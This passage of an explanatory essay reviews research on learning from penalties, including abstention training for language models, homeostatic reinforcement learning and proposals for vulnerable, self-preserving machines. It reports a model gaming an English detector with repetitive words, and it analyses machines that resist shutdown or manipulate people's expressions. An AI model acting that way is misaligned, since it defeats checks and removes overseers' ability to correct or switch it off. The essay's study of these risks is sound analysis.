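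| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Right on a single attempt | Right at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% |
| Rewards only | 74.1% | 91.2% |
| Penalties only | 75.7% | 96.9% |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3% | 95.5% |
| Both (PPO) | 76.6% | 96.3% |

Penalties alone produced nearly all the improvement in single-attempt accuracy, even though the procedure never reinforced a right answer. They also preserved the variety of the model's answers. After training on rewards alone, the model could no longer solve some problems in 256 attempts that it could solve before training.

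Qwen3-4B can write out long reasoning before it answers or respond more directly. With long reasoning, it solved 94.5% of MATH problems on a single attempt. Zhu and colleagues trained it in the direct mode, which they knew was less accurate. After training on penalties alone, the model in direct mode solved 94.0% of problems on a single attempt and 98.0% at least once in 64 attempts. With GRPO, the figures were 93.9% and 98.2%. Training on rewards alone didn't improve the model, because it reinforced the way the model was already answering. The penalties made that way of answering less probable, and a better one that the model already had took its place. Zhu and colleagues conclude that penalties refine what a model can already do rather than teach it entirely new behaviour.

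The best combination of the two signals gave right answers a tenth of the weight of wrong ones. It matched PPO at 76.6% on a single attempt and still reached 96.7% with 256 attempts. Performance declined noticeably after hundreds of updates on penalties alone, but not when the small reward was added.

### Where penalties alone fail

These models were already good at mathematics. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, repeated the experiment with tasks less familiar to the model. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, penalties alone raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B from 40.8% to 68.7%, close to the 71.0% it reached with rewards and penalties together. On SynLogic, a set of artificial logic puzzles, the model scored 1.5% before training. Penalties alone left that score unchanged, while rewards alone raised it to 24.8% and the two together raised it to 42.6%. On BBH,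 a set of tasks that take several steps of reasoning, penalties alone lowered the score from 45.2% to 41.2%.

Penalties alone taught models the least in new situations, where most of their answers are wrong. When a model fails 98.5% of the time, marking an answer wrong provides about 0.02 bits of information, compared with about 6 bits for marking one right. A penalty also moves most of the lost probability to other answers that the model already gives high probability, and on an unfamiliar puzzle nearly all of those are wrong too. This is some evidence against the view that penalties are what make a learner robust in new situations.

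Even on familiar problems, as much as 17 of the 28 points that Qwen gained from penalties might not have depended on the penalties being accurate. Its score on MATH500 still rose to 57.5% when Wu and colleagues gave rewards at random, and to 57.0% when they rewarded *incorrect* answers. They think that almost any training of this sort can bring out abilities a model already has, but that learning an unfamiliar task takes accurate feedback.

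Penalties alone can also do harm. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that the result depended on the model:

- Qwen2.5-7B-Math improved with either signal alone, but less than with both.
- DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already been through training on worked examples, got worse with either signal alone.
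- Qwen3-8B-Base made no steady progress with penalties alone and eventually produced garbled text. With rewards alone, it learned to guess answers without working them out.

Penalties can garble a model's text because each one takes probability away from tokens the model favours and spreads it over the rest. If nothing moves that probability back toward good answers, some of it ends up on tokens that make no sense.

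Two later papers identify other weaknesses. *AGPO* (2026) says that training on penalties alone improves a model's single-attempt accuracy slowly, because there are no right answers to compare with the wrong ones. *ResRL* (2026) points out that a wrong solution often has a lot in common with right ones, so penalising the whole solution can suppress good steps along with the bad one. The paper's method is designed to penalise only the parts that right solutions don't share.

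Other results are more favourable. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a model trained only on its wrong answers did about as well in the domain it had practised as one trained on both right and wrong answers, and better on some tests outside that domain. The best balance came from training on wrong answers alone in the first two stages and on both kinds in the last. Penalties also have an advantage when a checker is reliable in only one direction, the case *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) addresses. For example, a program that fails a test is certainly wrong, but one that passes a few tests may still contain a mistake, and a model can learn to pass the tests without getting better at the task.

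### What makes a wrong answer informative

Receiving more penalties doesn't always teach a model more, as it should if penalties taught simply by being unpleasant. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) describes an experiment in which the checker marked every answer in English wrong, even if it was correct. At first the models got almost nothing but penalties. A Qwen model then learned to answer in Chinese and began to improve at the task, while a model called OLMo learned to add repetitive words that fooled the program used to detect English. Both could learn because some of their answers escaped the penalty. The paper adds that a model can't learn anything useful in a domain where the checker marks every answer wrong, however many penalties it receives.

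Models also learn more from some wrong answers than from others. Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, trained a model to write solutions that look convincing but end in a wrong answer. A program that rates the quality of reasoning gave one of these solutions 3.34, a correct solution 3.21 and an ordinary wrong solution −3.13. The team then took models that had already been through reinforcement learning and trained them to prefer correct solutions to the convincing wrong ones. This raised the models' average scores, by 2.03% in the case of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and was the only way of using wrong answers that helped all three models tested. The gain is small, but it makes sense, because a model can learn the difference between right and wrong more precisely from a solution that fails at one subtle step than from nonsense it was unlikely to write anyway.

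A model can learn from wrong answers without being penalized for them. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) trained models to imitate reasoning that led to wrong answers. After one model trained on mathematics this way, its average score on general reasoning tests outside mathematics rose from 24.1% to 52.4%. Part of this gain may come from learning to write out its reasoning, but on some of these tests the wrong examples worked better than correct ones. A long solution with a mistake near the end still contains many good steps. *Learning from Failures* (2026) turns a model's failed attempts into exercises in correcting them, and reports better results than strong alternatives across 11 benchmarks.

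### Why models guess

Instead of giving a right or wrong answer, a model can *abstain*, for example by saying "I don't know". Whether it should depends on how large the penalty is for a wrong answer.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked an open model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. Part of the problem starts in the first phase of training. No pattern connects people to their birthdays, so a model can't work out a birthday it hasn't learned. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has had only this phase of training can be expected to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

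Later training could teach the model to abstain on such questions, but the usual scoring discourages this. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a random guess at a birthday has an expected score of 1/365, while "I don't know" scores 0. Any guess that might be right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining, so training a model to do well on such tests trains it to guess. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave some, but perhaps less than for a fair answer containing falsehoods.

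Kalai and colleagues write that people learn to admit uncertainty "in the school of hard knocks", whereas language models are always taking exams. They propose marking the exams differently, although the contrast seems to support the idea that a learner needs to suffer for its errors. A later version of the argument appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary for general readers, adds that hallucinations aren't inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

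Models can often estimate how likely they are to be right. A model is well *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that it is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, reproduced by Kalai and colleagues, show good calibration after the first phase of training and worse calibration after reinforcement learning. The first phase uses the loss −ln *p*, which is lowest on average when a model's probabilities match the actual frequencies. The guessing therefore comes at least partly from what later training rewards.

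### Putting a price on a wrong answer

Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses λ points, and abstaining earns 0. If the model has a probability *q* of being right, its expected score for answering is

*q* − λ(1 − *q*)

This is above 0 only if *q* is greater than λ/(1 + λ). With a penalty of 1, for example, the model should answer only if it is more likely right than wrong. To make it answer only when its chance of being right is above some target *p*, the marker has to set the penalty at *p*/(1 − *p*). The expected score then becomes

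*q* − (1 − *q*) × *p*/(1 − *p*) = (*q* − *p*)/(1 − *p*)

which is positive exactly when *q* is greater than *p*. If the target is 0.9, the penalty is 9. A model with a 0.8 chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 9 × 0.2 = −1, so it should abstain. With a 0.95 chance, it has an expected score of 0.95 − 9 × 0.05 = 0.5 and should answer.

Some human exams already penalise wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues suggest that tests for language models should do the same and state an explicit *confidence target* in each question, since a model can't be expected to follow a rule it hasn't been given. A user could set the target at 0.95 when looking up a drug dose and at 0.3 when collecting ideas for a pub quiz.

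Training one model to follow any target proved difficult. An earlier method, Explicit Risk Thresholding, put a randomly chosen target in each prompt and applied the matching penalty, but the model behaved almost identically whatever the target was. Its developers blamed noise from training on so many targets at once. Other researchers suggested that a single model lacks the capacity to follow them all.

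### How a routine step cancelled the penalty

He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, found a simpler explanation. The method used GRPO, which compares each response with the others in its group. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, as in the recipe described earlier, and then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards are spread:

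advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The advantage determines how strongly the procedure makes a response more or less probable. Suppose a model answers a question wrongly four times and abstains four times. With a target of 0.5, the wrong answers get −1 and the abstentions get 0. The average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are −1 for wrong answers and +1 for abstentions. With a target of 0.9, the wrong answers get −9. The average is then −4.5 and the standard deviation is 4.5, so the advantages are again −1 and +1. The penalty is nine times as large, but the model's weights change in exactly the same way.

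The same thing happens in every group that contains only two different rewards. If a fraction ρ of the responses get the higher reward, the advantages are

√((1 − ρ)/ρ) for the higher reward and −√(ρ/(1 − ρ)) for the lower one

and neither depends on the target. If all eight responses get the same reward, every advantage is zero. The size of the penalty can therefore make a difference only when a group contains right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Such groups were rare at the start of training and became rarer. Sampling 16 responses instead of 8 didn't solve the problem.

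He and colleagues stop dividing by the standard deviation, a remedy they call RLEC. In the example above, the advantages for a target of 0.5 are then −0.5 and +0.5, and for a target of 0.9 they are −4.5 and +4.5. But questions with high targets can now dominate the training and make it unstable. To counter this, they multiply all the rewards for a given target *p* by (1 − *p*)ᵇ. With *b* at 0, a wrong answer at a target of 0.9 loses 9 points and a right one earns 1. With *b* at 1, they are worth −0.9 and 0.1. The ratio is the same, so the model should still answer in the same cases. He and colleagues raise *b* gradually from 0 to 1, so that the model gets a strong signal early in training and a steadier one later.

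He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 30,000 questions, half of them about mathematics and half about short passages of text, some of which lacked the information needed for an answer. On eight benchmarks, as the target in the prompt rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions the model abstained on rose from about 19% to about 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from about 68% to about 81%. Models trained by the older methods hardly changed with the same prompts. When they put the division by the standard deviation back, the model behaved almost identically at every target, which is good evidence that this step was why the older models hardly responded to the target.

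On problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the model also abstained more often as the target rose, even in steps of 0.01. This trend continued up to 0.95, although training had only used targets up to 0.90. At lower targets, the model gave far fewer wrong answers and nearly as many right ones.

The model did not always reach the target accuracy, however. Its 81% was well short of 90%, and its results were worst on obscure facts. On SimpleQA-Verified, which tests such facts, its accuracy on the questions it answered averaged 38 percentage points below the target, hardly better than the 39 points for ordinary training. The formula encourages the model to answer only when its chance of being right is high enough, but the model has to estimate that chance itself.

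Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues had less success in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026). They trained Qwen3-14B on 504 trivia questions, with a reward of 1 − *p* for a right answer, −*p* for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Matching the penalty to the target gave a better average result than using a fixed penalty, but the three training runs differed so much that there may have been no real benefit. When the target rose from 0.65 to 0.85, the share of questions answered fell by 2.03 percentage points for the model trained with matching penalties and by 2.23 points for the model trained with a fixed penalty, so the wording of the prompt was apparently enough to cause the change.

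The two papers' results are more consistent than they seem. Terven and colleagues didn't divide by the standard deviation, but they used the same rewards as RLEC does when *b* is 1. With these rewards, raising the target from 0.65 to 0.85 lowers the reward for both right and wrong answers by 0.2 points. If all eight responses are answers, subtracting the average cancels this change, and the model again learns nothing about the target. In He and colleagues' experiments, the model also failed to distinguish targets when *b* was kept at 1 throughout. The experiments differ in other ways, including the amount of training, so this may not be the whole explanation.

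Terven and colleagues got a clearer result without changing the answering model. They trained a separate selector on 8,000 of the model's answers, marked right or wrong, to estimate how likely an answer was to be correct and withhold it if the estimate was too low. The selector let through answers to 30.9% of trivia questions, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong. A filter based on the original model's own confidence let through answers to only 20.2%, and 23.0% of those were wrong. The system became more reliable even though the answering model was never trained on its mistakes. But on questions from a different collection, the selector still scored worse than a system that always abstained.

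### Rewarding honest confidence

A model can also state how confident it is and leave the user to decide whether to rely on the answer. This works only if the model has no reason to exaggerate. Suppose it states a confidence *c* between 0 and 1, and *y* is 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A natural penalty, the distance between *c* and *y*, would reward exaggeration. A model with a 0.8 chance of being right would lose 0.32 points on average if it stated 0.8, but only 0.2 if it claimed to be certain.

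The *Brier score* deducts the square of the distance instead. If the model's chance of being right is *q*, the average deduction is

*q*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *q*)*c*² = (*c* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

If a model states a probability *c* that its answer is right, and the true chance is *q*, its average squared error is (*c* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The second term doesn't depend on *c*, and the first is smallest when *c* equals *q*. When *q* is 0.8, the model loses 0.16 on average by stating 0.8 and 0.20 by claiming certainty. Certainty has the higher loss because squaring penalizes a confident mistake much more than a hesitant one. A rule that gives the best expected score to an honest probability is called a *proper scoring rule*. Another such rule is the loss −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual outcome.

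Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use the Brier score in a method called RLCR. The model gets a point for a right answer, minus the Brier deduction:

reward = *y* − (*c* − *y*)²

The expected reward is *q*² − (*c* − *q*)², where *q* is the answer's chance of being right and *c* is the chance the model states. The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right.

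A proper scoring rule isn't enough by itself, because the reward must also favor useful answers. Damani and colleagues replaced the Brier score with a logarithmic one on a toy task where the model had to choose an option. With a 34% chance of being right, an honest model would get an expected reward of about −0.30. If it instead chose an option that didn't exist and stated a confidence of 0, it was certain to get 0. The model soon learned to do this on nearly every question, which made its calibration almost perfect and its accuracy 0. With the Brier score, it kept choosing real options and was right 34.4% of the time. Under the Brier score, an honest answer with any chance of being right has a higher expected reward than a deliberately useless one.

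A model that states a confidence of 0.8 in effect answers at every confidence target up to 0.8 and abstains at every higher one. At a target of *p*, a right answer scores 1 − *p* and a wrong one scores −*p*. He et al. prove that if you add up the model's scores over all targets from 0 to 1, twice the total equals the RLCR reward. For a right answer with a stated confidence of 0.8, both come to 0.96.

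With the 4-billion-weight model, RLEC fell short of the targets by less than RLCR, but RLCR did better on an overall score that also counted how many questions the model answered. With a 30-billion-weight model, RLEC did better on both measures. Models trained with RLCR stated their confidence only in steps of 0.1, so a user couldn't distinguish a target of 0.82 from one of 0.88.

### Penalties and the causal version

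These models became cautious because wrong answers were penalized, as a defender of the causal version could point out, but the penalty did not harm the models. The target represents how much a mistake would harm the user. Someone who might give a patient the wrong dose can convey how much is at stake by asking for 0.95, and the model can take that danger into account without being in danger itself.

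The absolute size of the penalty also matters less than one would expect if penalties worked by hurting. A penalty of 9 and a reward of 1 call for the same decisions as a penalty of 0.9 and a reward of 0.1, because the ratio is the same. Tang and colleagues likewise found that doubling the weight of right answers in training had a similar effect to halving the weight of wrong ones. They got the best results on new problems when wrong answers had twice the weight of right ones. The absolute sizes do affect how stable the training is and how much each question contributes to it, but engineers treat very large penalties as a problem to avoid.

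RLEC taught the model when to answer, which is part of being reliable, but the penalty had little effect on how many questions it could answer correctly. When He and colleagues required an answer to every question, their 4-billion-weight model got 57.4% right, compared with 58.2% for one trained only on whether its answers were right.

Penalties seriously damaged one model, the Qwen model that ended up producing garbled text. If nobody had restored an earlier copy, the agent's own wrong answers would have done it real harm. The damage didn't make the model learn better, and Zhu and colleagues avoided a similar decline in their own models by adding a small reward for right answers. But this is not a fair test of vulnerability, because nobody designed the damage to carry useful information.

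These experiments show that a system can learn something from being wrong without being harmed by its mistakes, but they leave open whether it must be harmed to learn robustly. Penalties alone failed on unfamiliar logic puzzles, RLEC remained badly overconfident about obscure facts, and the selector did worse on a new set of questions than it would have by answering none of them. A learner that could be harmed by its mistakes might have done better in these cases, but none of the studies included one.

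## Learners whose mistakes damage them

Some researchers want to build learners that their own mistakes can harm. The best-known proposal is *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), by the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio. They point out that people who define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals rarely ask whose goals they are. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, serves its owner's goal of a clean floor. Man and Damasio think an intelligent machine should also aim to preserve itself through homeostasis, as living things do.

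In Man and Damasio's account, feelings reflect how well the body is doing and help an animal decide how to behave. A machine with something equivalent would have its own motivation and its own way to evaluate its behavior. They suggest building such machines from soft materials. A steel arm mostly works normally until it breaks, which leaves little to regulate. Soft materials can stretch, tear a little and sometimes heal, and engineers have made artificial skin that detects where it is damaged. Man and Damasio expect these machines to work better across a range of environments, but their paper is a proposal and reports no experiments.

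### Reward as relief

Homeostatic reinforcement learning gives part of this idea a mathematical form. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, describe an animal's internal state *H* as a list of numbers *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on, such as its temperature and its glucose level. Each number has a set point, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, which is its ideal value. The animal's *drive* measures how far it is from its set points:

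*D*(*H*) = (|*s*₁ − *h*₁|ⁿ + |*s*₂ − *h*₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/*m*)

The constants *n* and *m* determine how quickly the drive grows with distance. If an outcome changes the internal state by *K*, its reward is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

*r* = *D*(*H*) − *D*(*H* + *K*)

Suppose *n* is 4 and *m* is 2. With only one variable, the drive is the square of the distance from the set point. An animal that is 4 units short of food has a drive of 16. If it eats 1 unit, the drive falls to 9, so the reward is 7. The same meal has a reward of 1 for an animal that is 1 unit short, and −1 for an animal already at its set point. If the first animal is also 5 units short of water, the meal's reward is about 3.1, because thirst now accounts for most of the drive. The formula also makes the animal cautious. If it is 4 units short of food and lacks nothing else, a guaranteed 2 units of food has a reward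 of 12, whereas an even chance of 4 units or nothing has an expected reward of 8.

Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal that maximises this reward also keeps itself as close as possible to its set points, as long as it gives less weight to later rewards. If *D*₀ is the drive at the start and *D*₁, *D*₂ and so on are the drives at later steps, adding up the rewards gives

*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + … = *D*₀ − (1 − γ)(*D*₁ + γ*D*₂ + γ²*D*₃ + …)

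The animal can't change *D*₀, so it can raise the total only by keeping the later drives low. If γ were 1, the total would depend only on the animal's starting and ending drives. It could then nearly starve and recover without losing any reward overall.

Under this equation, an agent already at its set point has a *D*₀ of 0, so its total future reward can't be above 0. Unless the designer counts death as a large distance from the set point, the agent loses no reward by dying early. An agent can therefore regulate its body without having a reason to stay alive.

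Keramati and Gutkin also show how an agent can learn to avoid fatal states without entering them. Their simulated agent starts 30 units from its set point and moves one unit toward or away from it at each step. At first it moves at random, so it has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of moving away ten times in a row. When it returns to a state it has visited before, it is less likely to repeat a step that took it farther from the set point. One agent never got more than 40 units from its set point in a million steps. Among 100,000 agents that took 1,500 steps each, the largest distance was 61 units. This works because the danger increases gradually and the agent can reverse each step, so it wouldn't help an animal at the edge of a cliff, where a single step can be fatal.

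In living animals, a wrong prediction can disturb the body directly. Keramati and Gutkin describe an experiment in which animals received a cue and then a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared, because the animals learned to warm themselves when the cue came. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the ethanol, and the animals overheated slightly. Over the next few sessions the response to the cue weakened.

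But an animal doesn't always learn from the effect on its body. In another experiment, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that gave them water by mouth, but not one that delivered the same amount straight to the stomach, though both would have relieved their thirst. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain computes the reward from an estimate of what food or drink will do, based on how it tastes and feels in the mouth. This would also explain why animals seek out saccharin, which has no calories. Evolution or earlier learning must first have connected the taste to the benefit, but once that connection exists, an animal can learn from the taste even without the benefit.

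### A network that changes its own learning rate

The formula for drive does not make a hungry agent worse at learning. In a 2022 experiment, Man and colleagues tested a classifier whose learning process was itself vulnerable. Their network classifies pictures of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection, or pictures of clothes from a similar one. The vulnerable part is its learning rate, which sets how far its weights move after an error. If the rate is too low, the network keeps outdated knowledge, and if it is too high, each new picture disrupts what the network has learned.

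Some digits raise the network's learning rate and others lower it. The network compares two versions of itself on recent labelled pictures to determine whether the rate should go up or down, then uses its own recognition of the digits to move the rate in that direction. Man and colleagues think this makes accurate recognition desirable to the network itself.

While the network is learning, the experimenters swap labels. For example, pictures of a 3 may start to count as 7s, and pictures of a 7 as 3s. The network then has to unlearn the old labels and learn the new ones. The fastest schedule had 500 swaps per epoch (one pass through the training pictures). MNIST has 60,000 training pictures, so a swap would come about every 120 pictures. If each swap involves two digits chosen at random, the network sees a given digit only about 60 times, on average, before its label changes again.

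Man and colleagues compared this network with one whose learning rate stayed fixed and, to test whether any variation in the rate would help, one whose rate wandered at random. The vulnerable network did slightly worse than the fixed one when labels were stable. It did far better when labels changed rapidly, and the fixed network's accuracy fell to near chance, which is 10% for ten digits. The vulnerable network also coped when the speed of the label swapping kept changing.

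In the original abstract, Man and colleagues presented this as evidence that "skin in the game" can improve fluid intelligence, the ability to deal with new problems. In their 2024 version for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, they said only that vulnerability "can confer some benefits".

### Whether vulnerability caused the benefit

A simpler explanation is that a network needs a high learning rate when labels keep changing, and this network was able to get one. Suppose a learner estimates a quantity by moving a fraction η of the way toward each new observation. If the quantity suddenly changes, after 60 observations the learner will have covered about 45% of the distance to the new value with η = 0.01, and 99.8% with η = 0.1. If the quantity stays the same but the observations are noisy, the faster learner's errors are about three times as large. A rate that suits stable conditions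 therefore does badly when things change quickly, whether or not anything can damage the learner.

Engineers already have ways to adjust a learning rate automatically. Adam, a widely used method, adjusts the step for each weight according to how large its recent gradients have been. Hypergradient descent raises the rate when successive adjustments point the same way and lowers it when they point in opposite directions. After a label swap, the adjustments should keep pointing the same way until the network has learned the new label, so the rate would rise when faster learning would help. Man and colleagues didn't compare their network with any method of this kind. If such a method did as well as their network, their result would show only that an adjustable learning rate helps.

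The benefit may also come from comparing two versions of the network. The comparison uses labelled pictures to show whether the learning rate should rise or fall, and a programmer could apply the result directly. Having the network raise its rate by recognising the right digit adds a step, and it is not obvious why that step would help.

Mistakes may not harm this network. In the published pseudocode, the effect on the learning rate depends on the digit the network predicts, not the digit in the picture. Suppose an 8 raises the rate and a 3 lowers it. If the network needs a higher rate and mistakes a 3 for an 8, the rate goes up as needed, and the mistake does no harm. If the effect depended on the digit in the picture, the rate would fall, and the mistake would leave the network less able to learn.

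If the program that produced the results works the same way, the experiment didn't test vulnerability to wrong predictions. The network could still be damaged if it classified nearly every picture as a digit that lowers its rate, but the damage would come from which digits it predicted and would be just as bad if every prediction were right.

To isolate vulnerability, an experimenter could train three networks that make the same comparison between two versions of themselves:

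- An *exposed* network gets the effect of the digit that is really in the picture, so a mistake can push its learning rate the wrong way.
- A *protected* network sets its learning rate directly, and the digits don't affect it.
- An *informed* network is also protected, but after each picture it receives a number that shows what the digit would have done to its rate.

If the exposed network did better than the protected one, the effects of the digits must have helped. But they may have helped just by providing information, because an unexpected fall in the learning rate is evidence that the network misread the picture. We could conclude that the harm itself was useful only if the exposed network did better than the informed one.

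If every picture had a label, the exposed network would probably do worse than the other two, because the labels would already reveal its mistakes and the harm would only make its learning rate less accurate. Vulnerability would be more likely to help if most pictures had no labels, since the effects of the digits would then be the main evidence of a mistake. Even then, the informed network would have the same evidence and could control its learning rate.

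### Later experiments with something to lose

No independent replication of the 2022 experiment seems to have appeared by December 2026, but several projects have developed the ideas behind it. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* uses deep networks to apply the theory of drives to what animals eat. Christov-Moore and colleagues, who argued for vulnerable agents in 2025, list ways to make simulated agents vulnerable. For example, an agent's sensors could become less precise as damage accumulates, or its eyesight could depend on how much energy it has left. These changes would be closer to injury than a changed learning rate, which can be good or bad.

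The mortal agent in *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* has a clearer stake, because damage brings it closer to death. Its developers found the same causal pattern in independently formed populations. However, the agent never faces uncertain information about its own condition, and the developers haven't tried other learning methods.

*OpenLife* (2026) describes six language-model agents that had to earn their continued existence under a budget. The developers organised each agent around its own persistence instead of an assigned task. Running out of budget would be real damage to the agent. But people also repaired the agents' failures and made changes that the agents asked for, and the developers call the work a proof of concept, not a controlled experiment. Testing whether the budget made the agents more capable would require comparing them with agents that had the same tools and a guaranteed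 income.

### Self-preservation and human control

A machine with the goal of preserving itself would further that goal by stopping people from switching it off. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that systems with almost any goal would tend to protect themselves, because a system that no longer exists can't achieve its goal. He thought designers would have to counteract this tendency, whereas Man and Damasio propose building it in.

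Man and Damasio also hope that a robot concerned with its own survival would work out much of its behaviour for itself. In a passage reproduced on the website Genetic Literacy Project, they write that its basic goals and values "would be organically discovered, rather than being extrinsically designed". This is attractive if the aim is a flexible robot, but designers who don't choose a robot's values can't make sure it will accept correction.

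The conflict can arise even if the robot is only designed to protect its parts. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) proposes giving an agent internal variables, such as energy and motor strain, with a preferred range for each, and not letting success at a task make up for a serious internal breakdown. This is sensible for a warehouse robot that could burn out its motors to move boxes slightly faster. But if the same robot had to lift a shelf off an injured person, its owner would want it to do so even if that burned out its motors.

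But a robot could regulate its internal states without resisting shutdown. Its designer could make it keep its temperature and battery charge within range while it is running, and count being switched off as no deviation. By Keramati and Gutkin's formula, such a robot loses no reward by being switched off at its set point. The objection is therefore strongest against machines that have survival as a goal, which are the machines Man and Damasio have in mind.

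### Suffering

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger objects that such machines might suffer. In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), he called for a ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. On his account, a system can suffer only if it is conscious, has a conscious model of itself, has states that are bad from its own point of view, and can't distance itself from those states because it doesn't recognise them as representations. Nobody knows how to test a machine for all four conditions. Metzinger is especially worried that people could copy a suffering program any number of times.

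There is no particular reason to think a digit classifier suffers when its learning rate falls. Its internal state can be better or worse for its learning, but it doesn't appear to model itself as a subject. Man and Damasio's proposal is much closer to what Metzinger wants to prevent, because they hope to produce equivalents of feeling and present their machines partly as a way to investigate consciousness.

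Whether the benefits of vulnerability are worth this risk depends partly on whether a warning has to hurt to change behavior. Leprosy can destroy the sense of pain, and people who have lost it often injure themselves badly without changing what they do. In *Pain: The Gift Nobody Wants* (1993), Paul Brand, a surgeon who treated people with leprosy, described sensors his team made that set off a sound or a light when someone pressed too hard on a tool. The patients understood the warnings but often ignored them and finished the job. The team then tried electric shocks, but some patients switched the system off when they were about to do something that would trigger it.

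This suggests that people sometimes need a warning to be unpleasant before they will act on it. But the patients could ignore the sound because they had other reasons to keep going, whereas a training procedure changes a neural network's weights in response to its loss, whatever else the network is doing. Brand's patients also show that damage by itself teaches very little. They could still be injured after they stopped feeling pain, and they were much worse off without it.

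### Whether empathy would make such machines safe

Man and Damasio respond to the worry about dangerous machines by arguing that robots that get better at feeling in general will also get better at feeling empathy, ScienceAlert reports. With Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023), they later argued that only vulnerable AI with full empathy can prevent "sociopathic robots". According to an article from USC Dornsife, Damasio's college at the University of Southern California, AI lacks even the fear of consequences that restrains human sociopaths.

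Man has since helped to test part of this reply. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) simulated two agents that each need food to maintain their energy. Only one, the possessor, can get food. In the simplest version, the possessor either eats or passes food to its partner at each step. Each agent's energy is either high or low, and the simulation ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

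Yoshida and Man gave some possessors information about the partner's energy, which they call *cognitive empathy*. They gave others *affective empathy*, which makes the partner's need count as part of the possessor's own:

*D* = *D*(possessor) + 0.5 × *D*(partner)

Possessors with only cognitive empathy did not learn to share food. Those with affective empathy learned to share even when they couldn't see the partner's energy and so had to pass food indiscriminately. Possessors with both kinds of empathy passed food more often when the partner needed it.

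A second experiment put the food at one end of a row of five squares and the partner at the other. The possessor had to infer the partner's condition from an outward expression, as people do from a face. It learned to do this by practising on its own expressions, which the simulation produced the same way as the partner's. With cognitive empathy alone, both agents survived only about 300 to 370 steps on average. A partner that started at its set point and never ate would have lasted about 333 steps. With affective empathy and a trained decoder for the expressions, the average was at least 2,100 steps.

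In a third version, both agents could move, and either could have an accident that left it unable to move until the other fed it. This made the agents more fully vulnerable, because an agent with too little energy could no longer get the food it needed. Only agents with affective empathy learned to bring food to an immobile partner.

These results count against the idea that empathy will develop by itself as machines get better at regulating their own states. The possessors had needs of their own, and some could see exactly what their partners needed, but they helped only after the experimenters added the partner's drive to theirs. The possessor in the simplest version didn't share even though the partner's death would end the simulation for both. One likely reason is that, under the drive formula described earlier, an agent at its set point loses no reward when the simulation ends.

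If designers have to add concern for others by hand, they could also add it to a machine that isn't vulnerable. Deleting the possessor's own drive from the equation leaves an agent that cares only about its partner and would never have to choose between its own needs and someone else's. The agents in these simulations use their own bodies to learn what an expression means, which is an advantage of having a body. But that depends on both agents expressing their needs in the same way, and a robot that overheats has no expression in common with a person who is frightened. A robot could learn about human expressions from people instead.

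Empathy of this kind also leaves some conflicts. Suppose each drive is the square of the deviation from a set point, and a robot counts being switched off as a deviation of 10, which adds 100 to its drive. If it gives a person's drive a weight of 0.5, it will let the person's deviation reach about 14 before it prefers to be switched off. A larger weight would make the robot less selfish, but it could still resist being switched off if it believed it was helping. Since it has to estimate a person's needs from outward signs, it might also learn to change the signs, for example by getting people to smile when nothing has improved.

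Empathy doesn't answer Metzinger's objection either. If drives in such machines did involve suffering, affective empathy would spread it from one machine to another. When a partner had a drive of 4, the empathetic machine's own drive would rise by 2.

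## Whether higher stakes improve prediction in people and AI models

None of the experiments with vulnerable machines changed the consequences of a mistake while keeping the information the same. Some experiments with people come close, because people already care about money. If two groups answer the same questions, and one can earn a hundred times as much for being right, the money is the most likely cause of any difference between them. It might make people try harder on each question or learn more from the answer. The causal version of the argument is about learning, so extra effort alone would support it only weakly.

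### Play money and real money

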